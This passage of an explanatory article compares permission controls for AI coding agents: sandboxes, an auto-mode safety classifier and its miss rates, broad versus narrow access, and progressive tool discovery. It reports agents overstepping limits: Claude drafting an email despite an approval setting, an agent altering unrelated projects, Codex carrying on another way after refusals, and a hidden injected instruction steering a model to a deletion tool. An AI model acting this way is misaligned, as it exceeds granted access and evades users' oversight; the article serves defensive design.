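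#### Allow freely inside a sandbox

Only the installation, the download and the upload need the network, so only those three prompt the user. If an administrator had already allowed the package registry and the code-hosting service, the user would see only one prompt, for the documentation page.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it measured, what kinds of task they involved or how it made the comparison. The figure covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. In the invented run, prompts fell by a similar proportion, from 18 to three, but they would fall by less in a task with more downloads.

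#### Let a classifier decide

Claude Code's classifier doesn't review reads or edits inside the project, so it would check ten of the 30 actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block something in about one run in 25. Claude would then usually find another way or ask the user for permission, so a few runs would be interrupted. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

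The classifier missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite a colleague's changes. In later tests with synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

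People who review prompts the way Anthropic's testers did would add little as a second check. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. A careful reviewer could do much better. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

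Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode is nevertheless becoming the norm. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode as of November 2026, with exceptions such as the configuration for health data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA.

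Users can't always tell which policy they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set an email tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chat application, Claude still created a draft without asking. They concluded that commercial agents often leave users with either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer they can't inspect. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

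### The case for broad access

Nobody can list everything a task will need before the agent starts. Follow-up requests make this harder, because by then the agent has read untrusted text that could influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's context before setting new permissions would be secure, but would discard what the agent had learned.

People also abandon safeguards that interrupt them too often. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval by the user was a factor in 80 of them. Some of those users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A looser safeguard can therefore protect people better than a strict one that they turn off.

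Finally, restricting an agent's access often means duplicating permissions that already exist. The code-hosting service records who may read each repository, but a company may have to repeat that decision in the agent's token, the proxy's list of websites, the gateway's list of tools and the sandbox's file rules. When an employee moves to another project, an administrator has to update all of them, and forgetting one either blocks the employee's work or leaves old access in place.

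### The case for narrow access

A limit set in advance works even when nobody is paying attention. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Limiting its access to a single folder would have prevented this without an approval prompt.

A limit on access also blocks routes that the user hasn't thought of. After another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Unlike refusing a prompt, which stops one action, hiding the password file in a sandbox stops every program inside it from reading that file.

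InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly favours fixed limits on files, network access and the execution environment over relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

The objection about unforeseen needs is strongest for files inside a project, because nobody knows exactly which ones a fix will affect. Access to those files is also less risky, since version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. The objection is much weaker for production databases and unrelated private repositories, which the login-button task would not need. A company can give the assistant the whole project and withhold those databases and repositories without losing much convenience.

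### When a restriction saves work

A restriction saves the user work when it settles a decision that would otherwise come up repeatedly. An "ask" rule doesn't do this, because the user still has to decide each time. In Yan's experiment, "never" would have been the best rule for private information, since it would have blocked only unrequested actions. Ten of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known in advance which actions the day would require, and mistaken "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the group.

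The participants who wrote rules spent an average of about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds of their total for writing four rules. They wouldn't have to write those rules again on a second day, so their total would fall further below the 142 seconds spent by the people who made every decision themselves.

A sandbox takes longer to configure, but a team that shares one configuration recovers that time sooner. Suppose an administrator spends two hours on a configuration that reduces the prompts in the login-button task from 18 to one. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, so each task would save about 136 seconds, and it would take 53 tasks to recover the two hours. A team of 50 developers could complete that many in a day or two, but a developer working alone might need months, and the configuration would probably need changes by then. Counting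 the time it takes to get back to interrupted work would lower the number of tasks needed, and counting the time spent debugging the sandbox would raise it.

### Loading tools only when needed

An agent can also have a short list of tools for reasons unrelated to security. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes one way to produce such a list, called progressive discovery:

1. The host fetches every server's tool list as usual but doesn't give the lists to the model.
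2. The model gets a search tool and looks for something like "update issue".
3. The host returns the names and short descriptions of the matching tools.
4. The model requests the full definition of the one it wants, then calls it.

Like Code Mode, progressive discovery saves tokens and leaves fewer irrelevant tools to confuse the model. The documentation suggests switching to it once tool definitions take up somewhere between 1% and 5% of the context. Below that, loading them all is simpler.

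The model decides what goes on the resulting list, so the list doesn't enforce least privilege, though it may look as if it does. If the hidden paragraph in issue 12 contains an instruction to delete a repository, the model can search for a deletion tool and the host will supply one. In a variant, the host connects to whole servers when the model decides it needs them, so a misled model could also add servers.

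A host can leave forbidden tools out of the search results. As with Uppala's proxy, it must also check each call against the user's or the agent's permissions, whether or not the model found the tool through a search.

Changing the tool list during a conversation can use more tokens than the shorter list saves. Model providers usually cache the beginning of a prompt, including the tool definitions, so that they don't have to process it again for every call. Adding or removing a definition can invalidate that cache. One solution is to give the model a single permanent tool, `call_tool`, that takes another tool's name as an argument. As with Cloudflare's `execute`, approval rules then have to depend on the contents of the call, in this case the inner tool's name.

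Access controls that remove tools partway through a task, such as Iyer and Suresh Babu's filter, could cause the same caching problem. A host can avoid it by keeping the tool list unchanged and refusing forbidden calls, although the model may then waste attempts on tools it isn't allowed to use.
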